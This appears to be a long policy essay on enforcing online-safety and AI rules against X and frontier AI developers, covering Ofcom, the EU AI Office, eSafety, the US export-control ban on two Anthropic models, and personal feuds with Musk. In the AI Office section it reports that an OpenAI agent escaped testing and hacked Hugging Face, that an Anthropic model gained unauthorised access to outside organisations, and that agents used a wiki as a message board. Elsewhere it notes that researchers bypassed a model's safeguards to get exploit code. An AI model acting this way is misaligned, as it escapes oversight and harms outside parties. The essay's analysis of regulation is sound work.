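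Both investigations have been slow. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, setting aside the questions about children's safety without clearing X or finding against it. It did this after finding that accounts without an age check could see some pornographic posts on X under certain conditions, a fault that X fixed as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault had no direct connection to the reports about Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in early December, almost eleven months after it began, with no provisional decision. The Commission had not announced a result either. The US states of Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok in November, too late to influence X's decisions in January.

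### Promises about hate and terror content

X has been more cooperative with Ofcom over illegal hate and terrorist content. In December 2025 Ofcom began checking how the largest social networks handle reports of this content, using evidence from groups such as the Community Security Trust, which protects British Jews, and Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim abuse. On 15 May 2026 it accepted public commitments from X, which Ofcom (2026) attributes to "intensive engagement" by its staff. Ofcom had not by then fined X or made any formal finding against it on the subject.

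X promised to review reports made through its British reporting tool within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, measured over three months. It also promised to block British access to accounts run by banned terrorist organisations, consult experts about its reporting system and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

These targets are more exact than the general duty in the Act, but X could meet both and still leave some reports waiting for days. If it reviewed 85% of reports in six hours and the other 15%, perhaps the difficult ones, in five days, the average would be about 23 hours. The targets also measure how quickly X reviews a post, and a fast review can still end in the wrong decision.

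The first quarterly report confirmed this second concern. X had promised to review content faster, and in October Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported that it was doing so, but that Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively it took illegal content down. An AI developer that commits to finishing a safety test within 30 days could likewise meet the deadline with a poor test, so the commitment should also specify the quality of the test.

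X supplies the performance data itself, so Ofcom's power to demand other information is important. X was willing to offer Ofcom some figures of its own choosing, but Law360 reported that X and two other companies challenged Ofcom's demands for moderation data in court and lost.

### Which step came before each change

The table sets each change in X's conduct beside the regulator's most recent step and the other pressures on X at the time.

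| Change by X | Regulator's step just before | Time between them | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed its report to eSafety, May 2023 | A letter listing the gaps | 29 days | Few that were public |
| Limited Grok's images to subscribers, 9 January 2026 | First contact from Ofcom | 4 days | Public outrage; politicians; other regulators |
| Stopped Grok's account from undressing real people, 14 January 2026 | Formal investigation by Ofcom | 2 days | The same, and some countries had blocked Grok |
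| Proposed changes to checkmarks, March 2026 | Fine, with a deadline backed by daily payments | About 3 months | Years of public criticism |
| Promised faster review of hate and terror reports, May 2026 | Compliance checks and talks with Ofcom | About 5 months | Campaign groups; attacks on British Jews |
| Agreed to open its advertising archive and data, July 2026 | Fine, with a deadline backed by daily payments | About 7 months | Lawsuits by researchers |
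| Fixed its age checks, by October 2026 | Ofcom raised the fault during its investigation | X acted immediately | Few that were public |

Persuasion worked better on X than the company's reputation would suggest. Four of the seven changes followed a letter, a conversation or a first contact, and the regulator had not imposed a penalty over the matter in any of those cases. But X always knew that the regulator could take stronger action. The transparency notice carried a possible penalty, and Ofcom was already investigating X when it pointed out the fault in the age checks. These cases are consistent with the "benign big gun", although they can't show that X would have ignored a regulator without such powers.

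The age checks are the best evidence that a regulator's request alone can get X to change something. The fault in them appeared only under particular conditions and few people seem to have known about it, so publicity probably didn't prompt the fix. The fault was probably also easy to fix.

The Grok restrictions are the weakest evidence that escalation works, although they followed Ofcom's steps most closely in time. By the second week of January, politicians, newspapers and users in many countries were also demanding restrictions, and some governments had blocked Grok. X might have acted on the same days even if Ofcom had done nothing. Concern about advertisers, app stores or its reputation would explain the timing equally well.

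The checkmark case is more informative because public criticism had already been tried. Critics had complained for years that the paid mark misled people, and X had made some changes to the system, but the Commission still considered it deceptive. X offered further changes only after the decision of December 2025. The deadline explains that offer better than the fine does, because only the threatened daily payments depended on what X did next. The Commission never had to impose those payments, as one would expect if the threat was credible.

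This is probably the most useful finding for the AI Act, and it is discouraging. If the threat of daily payments led X to propose changes, the tool that worked best here is one the AI Office probably lacks in disputes over a developer's model. One example can't prove that the threat had this effect. X may also have proposed changes because a cooperative attitude would help it in court, or because a written proposal takes little effort.

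X's July plan for researchers' access to data may owe as much to the prospect of more lawsuits as to the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, won access to X's data through the German courts so that it could study the Hungarian election. Alaphilippe cites that case and a Dutch one against Meta as evidence that companies change only under constant public, financial and legal pressure from several directions.

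Fabbri suspects that large platforms worry more about exposing how they work than about the fairly small fines they have received. If he is right, the Commission wasted some of its leverage by withholding the X decision. It had told Alaphilippe's organisation that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. In January 2026 the US House Judiciary Committee, whose Republican majority opposes the DSA, released what was then the only public copy of the decision, which is the best evidence in the law's favour. The Commission published its own copy in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

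### What the delay cost

In Australia the delay did the public little harm, since X had answered the questions by May 2023. The main harm was uncertainty, because for more than two years after that, other companies could hope that a merger would cancel a regulator's demands.

The European delay did more harm. Between August 2023 and the fine, users saw a checkmark that the Commission considers deceptive, and researchers struggled to study X during what the Commission called a period of "multiple consequential elections". X has until about mid-January 2027 to carry out its plan for the archive and researchers. If it takes that long, these two breaches will have lasted more than 40 months.

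Some of this time went to protecting X's rights. X complained about its access to the Commission's evidence, and the Commission had to answer every objection in a decision of about 180 pages. But 17 months is a long time to get from preliminary findings to a decision when the company supplied most of its arguments in writing. The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide after a model provider replies to its preliminary findings.

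A fine that came this late would have much less effect on a developer in a race. The racing developer described earlier values next year's payoffs at 63% of this year's, so it would weigh a penalty 27 months away at about 35% of its face value. If it released a new model every six months, it would have replaced the model that drew the fine four times before the fine arrived.

The delay over Grok had a different effect, because X restricted the image tool within weeks and the worst of the abuse on the platform presumably fell with it. But it is still unsettled whether X should have assessed the risk before releasing the tool, and that is the question that matters to other developers. A company planning a similar feature in the summer of 2026 still didn't know whether it would be penalized for skipping that assessment. If X had refused to restrict Grok, an ordinary investigation would have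 left the tool running for most of the year, and only an interim measure could have been fast enough.

All of this evidence comes from X, which is an unusual company. Few developers have an owner as combative as Musk or a government that will join their lawsuits, so most would probably settle sooner. But X was also an easy case in one way, because regulators asked it for things it could give without much harm to its business. It answered some questions, sped up its moderation and agreed to open an archive. Even the restriction on Grok removed only one use of one feature. None of the three regulators has yet had to make X give up a product it considered essential, as an AI regulator would have to do if it told a developer to hold back its best model.

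## Would a regulator really remove a model from the market?

Before a developer refuses an order to hold back its best model, it will try to predict how the dispute would end. Game theorists do this by backward induction. They predict the last decision first, then use that prediction to work out the decision before it.

Suppose a developer has refused a safety test and paid the fine, and the regulator must now either ban the model or back down. A full ban would bring the regulator a benefit of 5 and a harm of 8, for a net result of −3. Backing down would weaken its authority, for a net result of −2. Since −2 is better than −3, the regulator backs down. The developer can predict this, so it refuses the test and ignores the threat of a ban.

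Suppose the regulator can also impose a partial restriction with a benefit of 2 and a downside of 1. It gets +1 if it acts and −2 if it backs down, so it will act. The developer knows this, so the smaller threat is credible. The developer will take the test if the restriction would be worse for it than the test.

These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result. A regulator that has publicly promised a ban loses more by backing down, and once that loss exceeds 3, the ban becomes the better choice. The developer may also be unsure of the regulator's figures. If it would lose 1 by taking the test and 10 from a ban, it should take the test whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of a ban, so a threat that is probably a bluff can still work on a developer that would lose little by complying.

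### What makes a ban expensive

Removing a model usually does the most harm to the people who use it. When Italians lost access to ChatGPT in April 2023, the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, according to the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky. Part of the recovery may have come from people getting around the block, because the use of tools for doing so rose at the same time. ChatGPT was four months old then, and a company that has since built its customer service on a model could not replace it in two days.

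Public bodies depend on the models too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September 2026, according to Cornelißen. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that before August, European officials could see such models only if the companies volunteered access. The Commission can now demand access for an evaluation, but a developer it had just expelled would probably offer no more than the law requires.

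Politicians may turn against the regulator as well. Within days of the Italian order, Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, publicly called it disproportionate. Foreign governments can retaliate with tariffs, and the United States could in principle respond to a European ban on one American model by withholding others.

When some users get around a block, it achieves less, but people who obey it still lose access. Brazil tried to prevent this when it blocked X in 2024, by threatening a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day for anyone who reached the site through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Few democracies would want to fine office workers for using a blocked chatbot.

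### How the AI Office has begun

Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that the AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. According to Mätzler, who represents model providers, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

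Most of these requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to it, and both had serious incidents to explain. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

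Six days later, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers should "get their house in order". At the same briefing, he gave his warning about restricting, withdrawing or recalling models, which he limited to "extreme cases". A public warning makes it harder for the Commission to back down, which makes the threat of a ban more credible. But in the remarks that Cornelißen quotes, Regnier set no deadline and did not say what would count as an extreme case, so the Commission can wait a long time without visibly breaking its word.

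The Commission then demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November it asked for more, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

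The Commission had not opened a formal case by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing the replies but could open investigations of both companies that month. The X case began at roughly this pace. If a decision on OpenAI or Anthropic also took two more years, it would come at the end of 2028.

The Office may have trouble making a threat of recall credible even if it wants to. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts testing before a model is on the market, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.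 A developer that expects to win in court will take the threat less seriously.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of sanctions, up to removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about themselves. The second request may matter more for credibility, because a regulator that cannot check a developer's claims will struggle to defend a ban.

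### Five governments that did exclude a service

At least five governments have cut off a well-known platform or AI service since 2023, even though the simple example suggests that regulators will not carry out a full ban. All five restored access within six weeks.

| Exclusion | Legal basis | Length | What the company gave | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Urgent order under EU data protection law | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, a way to refuse use of personal data for training, age confirmation | OpenAI met the regulator's main conditions |
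| Brazil, X, 2024 | Supreme Court order, citing Brazil's internet law and X's lack of a legal representative | 39 days | Blocked the disputed accounts, named a representative, paid 28.6 million reais in fines | The court found that X had obeyed its orders |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Ministerial regulation on prohibited online content | 22 days | Written promises to prevent misuse | The ministry accepted them but kept the right to block Grok again |
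| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 12 days | Extra safeguards against sexualised images | The regulator was satisfied that the safeguards were in place |
| United States, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | 18 days | A new safeguard, plus promises on testing and information sharing | The Commerce Department reviewed the changes and dropped the licence requirement |

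Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by geo-blocking the country, which the Garante had not ordered. On 11 April the Garante published clear conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month, and OpenAI returned on 28 April. The Garante did not fine OpenAI until December 2024. It had started near the top of the pyramid and moved down.

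Brazil came closer to the ladder that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. X refused court orders to block certain accounts, the fines grew, and X closed its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative. The Supreme Court then blocked X, which had about 20 million Brazilian users. It also collected some of the fines from the accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with the same controlling owner, which shows how a court may reach a company that has left the country. X eventually complied, after saying it would not. This was the longest of the five exclusions and produced the most reluctant concession.

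Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over the sexualised images but left X available, so they fully banned one product while only partly restricting the company.

The American case is the most relevant because it is the only one aimed at particular models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

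The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same things. The company still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so the settlement also inconveniences customers.

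Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of serious weaknesses and computing power for joint research. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the deal in similar terms. The government relaxed the controls in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later.

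### Why these bans were cheap enough to carry out

In most of these cases, few people depended on the product yet. ChatGPT was four months old, Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic's customers could go back to its earlier models. X was well established in Brazil, but it was a social network, and hospitals didn't depend on it for their records. None of the five governments removed a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products, so the cases don't show that a regulator would.

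The bans were also short, and a ban has a much lower cost if the company gives in quickly. Suppose the cost of 8 in the example is for a ban that lasts a year. If the developer gives in after four weeks, the cost is only about 0.6. The regulator may still get the full benefit of 5, since the developer now complies, and would then gain 4.4 instead of losing 3.

This makes a ban partly a contest over who can wait longer. A regulator has little reason to hesitate if it expects the developer to give in within weeks, and a developer that knows this will see little point in resisting. If the regulator expects a year of defiance, the ban looks too damaging and the developer can safely resist. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted their customers back and could meet the government's conditions within a month. A developer that had to abandon its main product to satisfy the regulator might hold out much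 longer.

The five cases also leave out bans that regulators considered but rejected, and bans that never ended. China has blocked Facebook for more than fifteen years without getting it to accept Chinese censorship. Exclusion seems to work on companies that want to return and can accept the government's demands.

Timing matters most for the AI Office. Restricting a model in the first days after its release, before customers have switched to it, is far less disruptive than recalling it a year later. The Office can hardly act that early if it first requests documents and then spends months reading the replies.

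### When the company threatens to leave

A developer can threaten to leave the market before the regulator acts. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In January 2021 Google told the Australian Senate that it would withdraw its search engine if a law forced it to pay news publishers. Parliament softened the law before passing it, and Google stayed.

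Backward induction also applies to a developer's threat to leave the EU. Suppose a developer makes €1 billion a year in profit on €4 billion of EU revenue, and the safety tests it objects to would cost €50 million a year. If it left, it would give up that profit to save €50 million a year. It would also lose customers to rivals, some of them permanently. The regulator can therefore insist on the tests without expecting the developer to leave.

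A regulator should take a threat of partial withdrawal more seriously than a threat to leave the market. Meta never left Canada over a similar law on payments for news, but in August 2023 it removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, because news brought it little money. In 2024 it withheld some of its new Llama models from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Holding back one product irritates the regulator's own public and costs the developer little, so the threat is credible. A regulator's threat of a partial restriction is credible for the same reason.

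A threat to leave is also stronger when several developers make it together. If one leading developer leaves, its customers can switch to another. But if all the leading developers refuse the same test, banning their models would leave European companies with only those of other developers. The regulator's cost of 8 could then be far too low. A regulator can reduce this risk by dealing with each developer separately and settling first with those willing to comply.

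### Bans on models that anyone can copy

In January 2025 Italy's Garante ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell them, and Microsoft was offering R1 through its cloud service.

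The order still made sense as data protection, because people who ran R1 on their own machines sent no data to China. It would have been nearly useless against a dangerous ability in the model. In the example, surviving copies might cut the benefit of a ban from 5 to 1. Even if the harm from the ban also halved, to 4, because some users could keep their copies, the regulator would again be left with −3. Criminals would keep using the model after law-abiding companies had to stop. A threat to recall published weights is therefore hardly credible, and a regulator would do better to threaten the developer's next release.

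### Should a regulator or a court decide?

Under the platform laws, a judge decides whether to block a platform, but the Commission itself decides whether to remove a model from the market. A developer that challenges the Commission's decision in court must obey it in the meantime, unless it persuades the EU's judges that suspending it is urgent.

The June order shows what can go wrong when officials decide alone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no specific details of the security concern. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that the company had no hearing beforehand and called the order disproportionate.

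The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department took a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, and applied it to nearly all foreigners. Export law covers the "release" of technology, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because export law does not treat finished software as a release of its source code just because someone could laboriously reconstruct that code.

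A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which left very little time for a ruling. Judicial review after the event is weak protection against an 18-day ban, because a company facing one will usually negotiate an end to it before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

Requiring a court's approval would protect developers better, and it might make the threat of exclusion more credible. Judges do not have to worry about tariffs or angry businesses lobbying their minister, so they would not face some of the pressures that make a regulator back down. But the regulator still has to bring the case, and it faces those pressures when it does. Judges are also slower, and few of them can assess a dispute over an AI model's ability to break into computers.

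Brazil's ban on X shows that involving a court does not guarantee separate decision-makers. The judge who had ordered X to block the accounts also imposed the fines and then the ban. Three days later, a panel of five Supreme Court judges that included him upheld the ban.

In June Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process". In October Politico published the company's own proposal, a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer switch off a model with an unexplained letter.

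Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The company has an interest in making it harder to block models, since two of its own were recently blocked for 18 days.

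The larger problem with the bill's test is that a developer could protect itself from a ban by refusing to let the government examine its model. Without an examination, the government could hardly prove that the model poses an imminent catastrophe. The test also requires near certainty about a danger that may be serious even at a 4% chance.

Lawmakers could fix this by splitting the decision between the regulator and a court. The regulator could restrict a new model on its own for, say, 14 days, giving written reasons, and a court would have to approve anything longer. The court could extend the restriction if the regulator proved either a serious danger or simply that the developer had refused a lawful test. A refusal is easy to prove, and a judge can rule on it without knowing much about AI. The developer could end the restriction at any time by allowing the test, which would also help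 keep the ban short enough for the regulator to sustain.

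## What happens when the dispute becomes personal?

Backward induction assumes that both sides care only about what they stand to gain or lose, but people also care about being insulted. In two disputes over online safety, Elon Musk quarrelled publicly with officials and politicians, and for a while the quarrels got more attention than the law.

Personalisation happens when a dispute about legal duties becomes a public conflict between named individuals. It differs from individual accountability, which is a legal tool. If a regulator fines an executive for signing a false risk assessment, the executive can see the evidence, answer it and appeal. If the regulator calls the same executive a menace on social media, no court will test the claim, and complying with the law may not end the conflict.

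### The stabbing video and the Commissioner

On 15 April 2024, an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon at a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, wanted the large platforms to remove it. eSafety said that Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Reddit and Telegram complied.

*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (Kennett, 2024) records that one of the Commissioner's staff sent X a removal notice on 16 April, listing 65 posts. X complied only in part, agreeing to block the posts for Australian internet addresses. The Commissioner wanted them hidden worldwide, because the many Australians who use virtual private networks could still see them. On 22 April the Federal Court ordered X to hide the posts from everyone for two days, and it later extended the order into May. Accounts differ on whether X obeyed.

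Musk began posting about Inman Grant on the day of the order. He called her the "eSafety Commissar" and told his more than 190 million followers that she was demanding global bans on content. Australian politicians joined in, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called Musk "an arrogant billionaire", according to The Independent's *Australia drops legal action against X*.

*It's Everyone's Problem* (Jankowicz, Gomez-O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024) reports that X users then mentioned Inman Grant or her office 73,694 times on 23 April, about 500 times the daily average of 145 for most of 2023. The researchers used a language model and a list of abusive keywords to sort a sample of 1,054 posts from 22 and 23 April. They classed 83% as negative and about 10% as threatening.

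Those percentages are rough. The researchers used the keywords to recheck only the posts that the model had classified as neutral or positive, so the second check could only raise the negative share. "Negative" also includes ordinary criticism of a public official. Musk did not start the abuse, which began about a week before his first post about her, and the court order was also major news. But he probably made the abuse much worse, and some of it was dangerous. Inman Grant told the BBC that she had received credible death threats, people had published her children's names, and Australian police had warned her against travelling to the United States (BBC's *'These aren't just words'*).

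In May, Justice Kennett refused to extend the order. The Act requires a platform to take "all reasonable steps" to make the material inaccessible to people in Australia. He accepted that this included Australians who disguise their location, but he did not think it reasonable to make X delete the posts for the whole world. That would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, and experts for both sides agreed that an American court would not enforce the order.

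Musk's quarrel with the Commissioner doesn't explain why she lost, because a politer company with the same lawyers would probably have won too. According to AAP, Musk posted that he was "not trying to win anything".

On 5 June the Commissioner dropped the whole case, including her claim for a penalty. She gave cost as a key reason, and eSafety also cited its other litigation. X had separately challenged the notice before a tribunal, and eSafety says the two sides later settled that case. So neither the court nor the tribunal ruled on whether the video was bad enough to justify the notice.

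The May ruling had already made the case a poor one to continue, so she did not necessarily drop it because of the abuse. Her office also kept pursuing X over its unanswered transparency questions, and won a penalty in 2026.

### Breton's letter

On 12 August 2024, a few hours before Musk was due to interview Donald Trump live on X, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, Thierry Breton, posted a public letter to Musk. Breton mentioned the interview and the riots then taking place in Britain, and warned that the effects of illegal content in the EU could be relevant to the Commission's open case against X. Musk answered with an obscene line from the film *Tropic Thunder*. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, accused Breton of stretching a European law to cover American politics (Hetzner, 2024, *EU warns Elon Musk over X compliance*).

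The Commission disowned the letter the next day. Breton had not agreed its timing or wording with the Commission's president or the other commissioners. A spokeswoman denied any wish to interfere in the American election, and the Commission refused to comment on Musk's insults (Kroet and Armangau, 2024, *EU Commission not drawn on Musk insults against Breton*). Some officials were angrier in private, and Gruber (2024) quotes one who thought the DSA "too important to be misused by an attention-seeking politician".

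The digital rights groups ARTICLE 19, Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also objected, telling Breton that enforcement should follow evidence, not political sentiment. In ARTICLE 19's *EU*, they complained that his letter confused illegal content with harmful but legal content, and never explained why an interview with a presidential candidate called for precautions in Europe. Their objection was reasonable because the DSA makes platforms assess the risks of their systems, and it's hard to see what X could have done about an interview that had not yet happened, short of censoring it.

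Breton left the Commission in September 2024 (Nusca (2024)), and the case against X continued without him. None of the three breaches behind the December 2025 fine concerned Trump.

On 23 December, eighteen days after the fine, the US State Department barred Breton and four European campaigners from the United States. It used a section of immigration law covering people whose entry could have "serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*. Sarah Rogers, the official who named the five, cited the letter to Musk as the reason for including Breton. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat (2025), in *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*).

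Breton had been out of office for 15 months, so the ban could not change anything he did as a regulator, but it could still affect his successors. TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans Over Alleged Pressure* reports that the State Department warned it might add more names if others "do not reverse course". Unlike a tariff, which falls on exporters, a visa ban falls on the official, who may have family or future work in America. No public evidence shows that a serving EU official has softened a decision because of the ban, though an official who had done so would be unlikely to say so publicly.

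### How a quarrel gets in the way

Insults can make a company less willing to comply even when the penalties stay the same. Suppose a developer would lose €50 million by accepting a safety test and expects €80 million in penalties if it refuses. It should accept on those figures, but suppose its owner has publicly sworn never to give in to a particular official and would pay €40 million to avoid the embarrassment. Accepting now costs him the equivalent of €90 million, so he refuses. The regulator would have to raise the expected penalty by more than €10 million to offset the effect of the quarrel.

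The figures are invented, but the criminologist Lawrence Sherman described a similar effect in 1993. His defiance theory tries to explain why the same punishment makes some people obey the law and others break it more. Offenders break it more when they think the sanction is unfair, have weak ties to the people imposing it, feel that those people are condemning them and not just what they did, and refuse to feel ashamed. An official's rudeness can make even a deserved penalty seem unfair.

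Sherman based his theory partly on experiments in American cities in which police arrested some domestic violence suspects and not others. Arrest tended to reduce repeat violence among suspects with jobs and increase it among those without, who had less to lose. Technology companies are very different from these suspects. Boards and lawyers usually restrain an angry chief executive, and other shareholders don't want to lose money because of his pride. The theory fits best where one person controls the company and nobody can overrule him.

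Braithwaite's work on shaming offers a way to avoid this reaction. He distinguishes stigmatising shaming, which treats the offender as a bad person, from reintegrative shaming, which condemns the act and then welcomes the offender back. He and Toni Makkai tested the idea in Australian nursing homes. Compliance improved after visits from inspectors who disapproved of breaches but treated the staff with respect, and fell after visits from those who stigmatised them. This evidence is more relevant to AI developers because it concerns regulated businesses, though nursing home managers met their inspectors in person and had no mass audience.

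An AI regulator could apply this by announcing exactly what a developer failed to do, what would fix it and, later, that it has been fixed. Alongside the pyramid of sanctions, Braithwaite also recommends a "pyramid of supports", in which regulators build on what companies do well so that the leading companies raise the standards of the rest. The AI Office could, for instance, publish good examples of developers giving access to evaluators, which would give a proud owner something to gain by cooperating.

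An official who attacks the owner in public also makes it easier for the company's lawyers to allege bias, because EU law entitles everyone to impartial treatment by the EU's institutions. When X announced its challenge to the €120 million fine, it accused the Commission of bias. The EU's judges have not yet ruled. An older case suggests that such a complaint can embarrass the Commission without stopping it. In 2015 the European Ombudsman criticised the former competition commissioner Joaquín Almunia for statements that implied he had decided Crédit Agricole was guilty before the investigation ended. The Commission still fined the bank the following year.

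Supporters can do more practical damage. Campaigners set out to overwhelm Inman Grant's office with freedom of information requests, which rose by more than 3,000%, according to Jankowicz and colleagues. While staff answer those requests, they can't help people who report abuse. The AI Office would be vulnerable to the same tactic because its evaluation unit is small and Europeans have a right to request Commission documents.

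In *Digital Authoritarianism*, Citron and Waldman (2025) describe a related tactic they call the "authoritarian two-step". They argue that Musk incited harassment of American government employees and then falsely accused a journalist of abuse, which exposed the journalist to real abuse. If they are right, a regulator can't count on the press to correct the story, because reporters may become targets too.

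Critics also worry that a regulator absorbed in one feud will neglect other companies. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. In 2024 eSafety had five other cases involving X. That could mean the office was preoccupied with Musk, or that X refused more often than its rivals.

### When the owner is the right target

Regulators sometimes have to involve the owner personally. If one person decides whether a company obeys the law, a penalty that he can charge to the company may not change his mind. Naming him can also stop him from using a chain of subsidiaries to avoid responsibility.

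As Fabbri explains, the Commission addressed its decision on X to Musk himself, as well as to X's Irish subsidiary and two holding companies above it. In competition law, the EU courts presume that a parent company that owns all of a subsidiary has decisive influence over it, unless the parent can show otherwise. The Commission applied the same reasoning to Musk, the majority shareholder at the top of the chain, which is why it had asked for the turnover of all his businesses.

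On that reasoning, Musk is liable because he controls X, and the Commission doesn't have to prove that he designed the checkmark or meant to mislead anyone. This reasoning may not apply to many AI developers. Meta and Musk's AI business each have a dominant owner, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't, and nobody has tested whether the Commission can hold an owner liable this way under the AI Act.

France has opened a criminal investigation into suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse images and sexual deepfakes, among other offences. In February 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office searched X's Paris offices and asked Musk and Yaccarino to attend voluntary interviews in April, as the people who had run the platform in fact or in law. Such a summons is not a charge, but the dispute still became personal when Musk called the search a political attack.

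New Mexico's lawsuit comes closest to blaming Musk for his own decisions as the head of an AI developer. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed an 83-page complaint under state consumer protection law on 1 December 2026 (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in New Mexico. Reports differ on which companies the state is suing, but all list Musk as a defendant. The attorneys general who sued over Grok the month before were suing several of his companies, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

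The most important allegation for Musk's own liability is that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned him and xAI, and that management ignored the warnings (Faisal, 2026, in *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children*). The state has good reason to name him if it can prove that he knew of the danger and chose to go ahead, but naming him will have added mostly publicity if it can prove only that he owns the company. No court has yet tested these claims.

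New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). If a court counted 60 images as 60 violations, the total would be $300,000, which is very little for Musk. The state also wants the defendants' profits and a permanent court order, which could cost them far more. Torrez used restrained language in the announcement. He criticised what "technology companies" do and left the accusations against Musk to the complaint, where Musk can answer them.

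The best evidence that pressure on one person can change a company comes from the messaging service Telegram. French police arrested its founder and owner, Pavel Durov, in August 2024. A month later, Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if they made a valid legal request. Durov said the policy had hardly changed, but Telegram's own reports show that it met 14 American requests in the first nine months of 2024 and about 900 over the whole year.

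That result should worry anyone who thinks regulators can always ignore the owner. But Durov faced arrest and possible prison, which no AI regulator can threaten on its own, so the case is little evidence of whether a modest personal fine would have persuaded him. A named-manager rule of the kind proposed for AI developers is a much weaker tool, although the manager would at least know the duty in advance.

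### Which safeguards have been tested

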